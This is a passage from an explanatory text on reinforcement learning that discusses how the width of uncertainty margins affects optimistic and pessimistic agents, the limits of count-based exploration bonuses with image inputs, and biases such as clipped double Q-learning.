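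Margins that are too wide do less damage to the guarantees, because the true value still lies inside them and the proofs still hold. But an optimistic agent then explores for longer than it needs to, as with the simpler version of UCBVI, and a pessimistic agent may reject good options that have been tried only a few times.

More elaborate methods have the same weakness in other forms. H-UCRL requires the true next state to lie within its margins, and a robust planner requires the true model to be in its set. Rashid and colleagues' method needs a sensible way to count visits, which is difficult when the agent sees camera images, because it almost never sees the same one twice. If the count treats a new room as a familiar one, the bonus there is small and the agent has little incentive to explore it.

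Some biases help without any measure of uncertainty. Clipped double Q-learning uses the lower of two value estimates, and the survival instinct can help an offline agent perform well even when its rewards are wrong. But neither provides a way to determine how large the bias should be, so designers often choose it by running the trained agent and checking its score.
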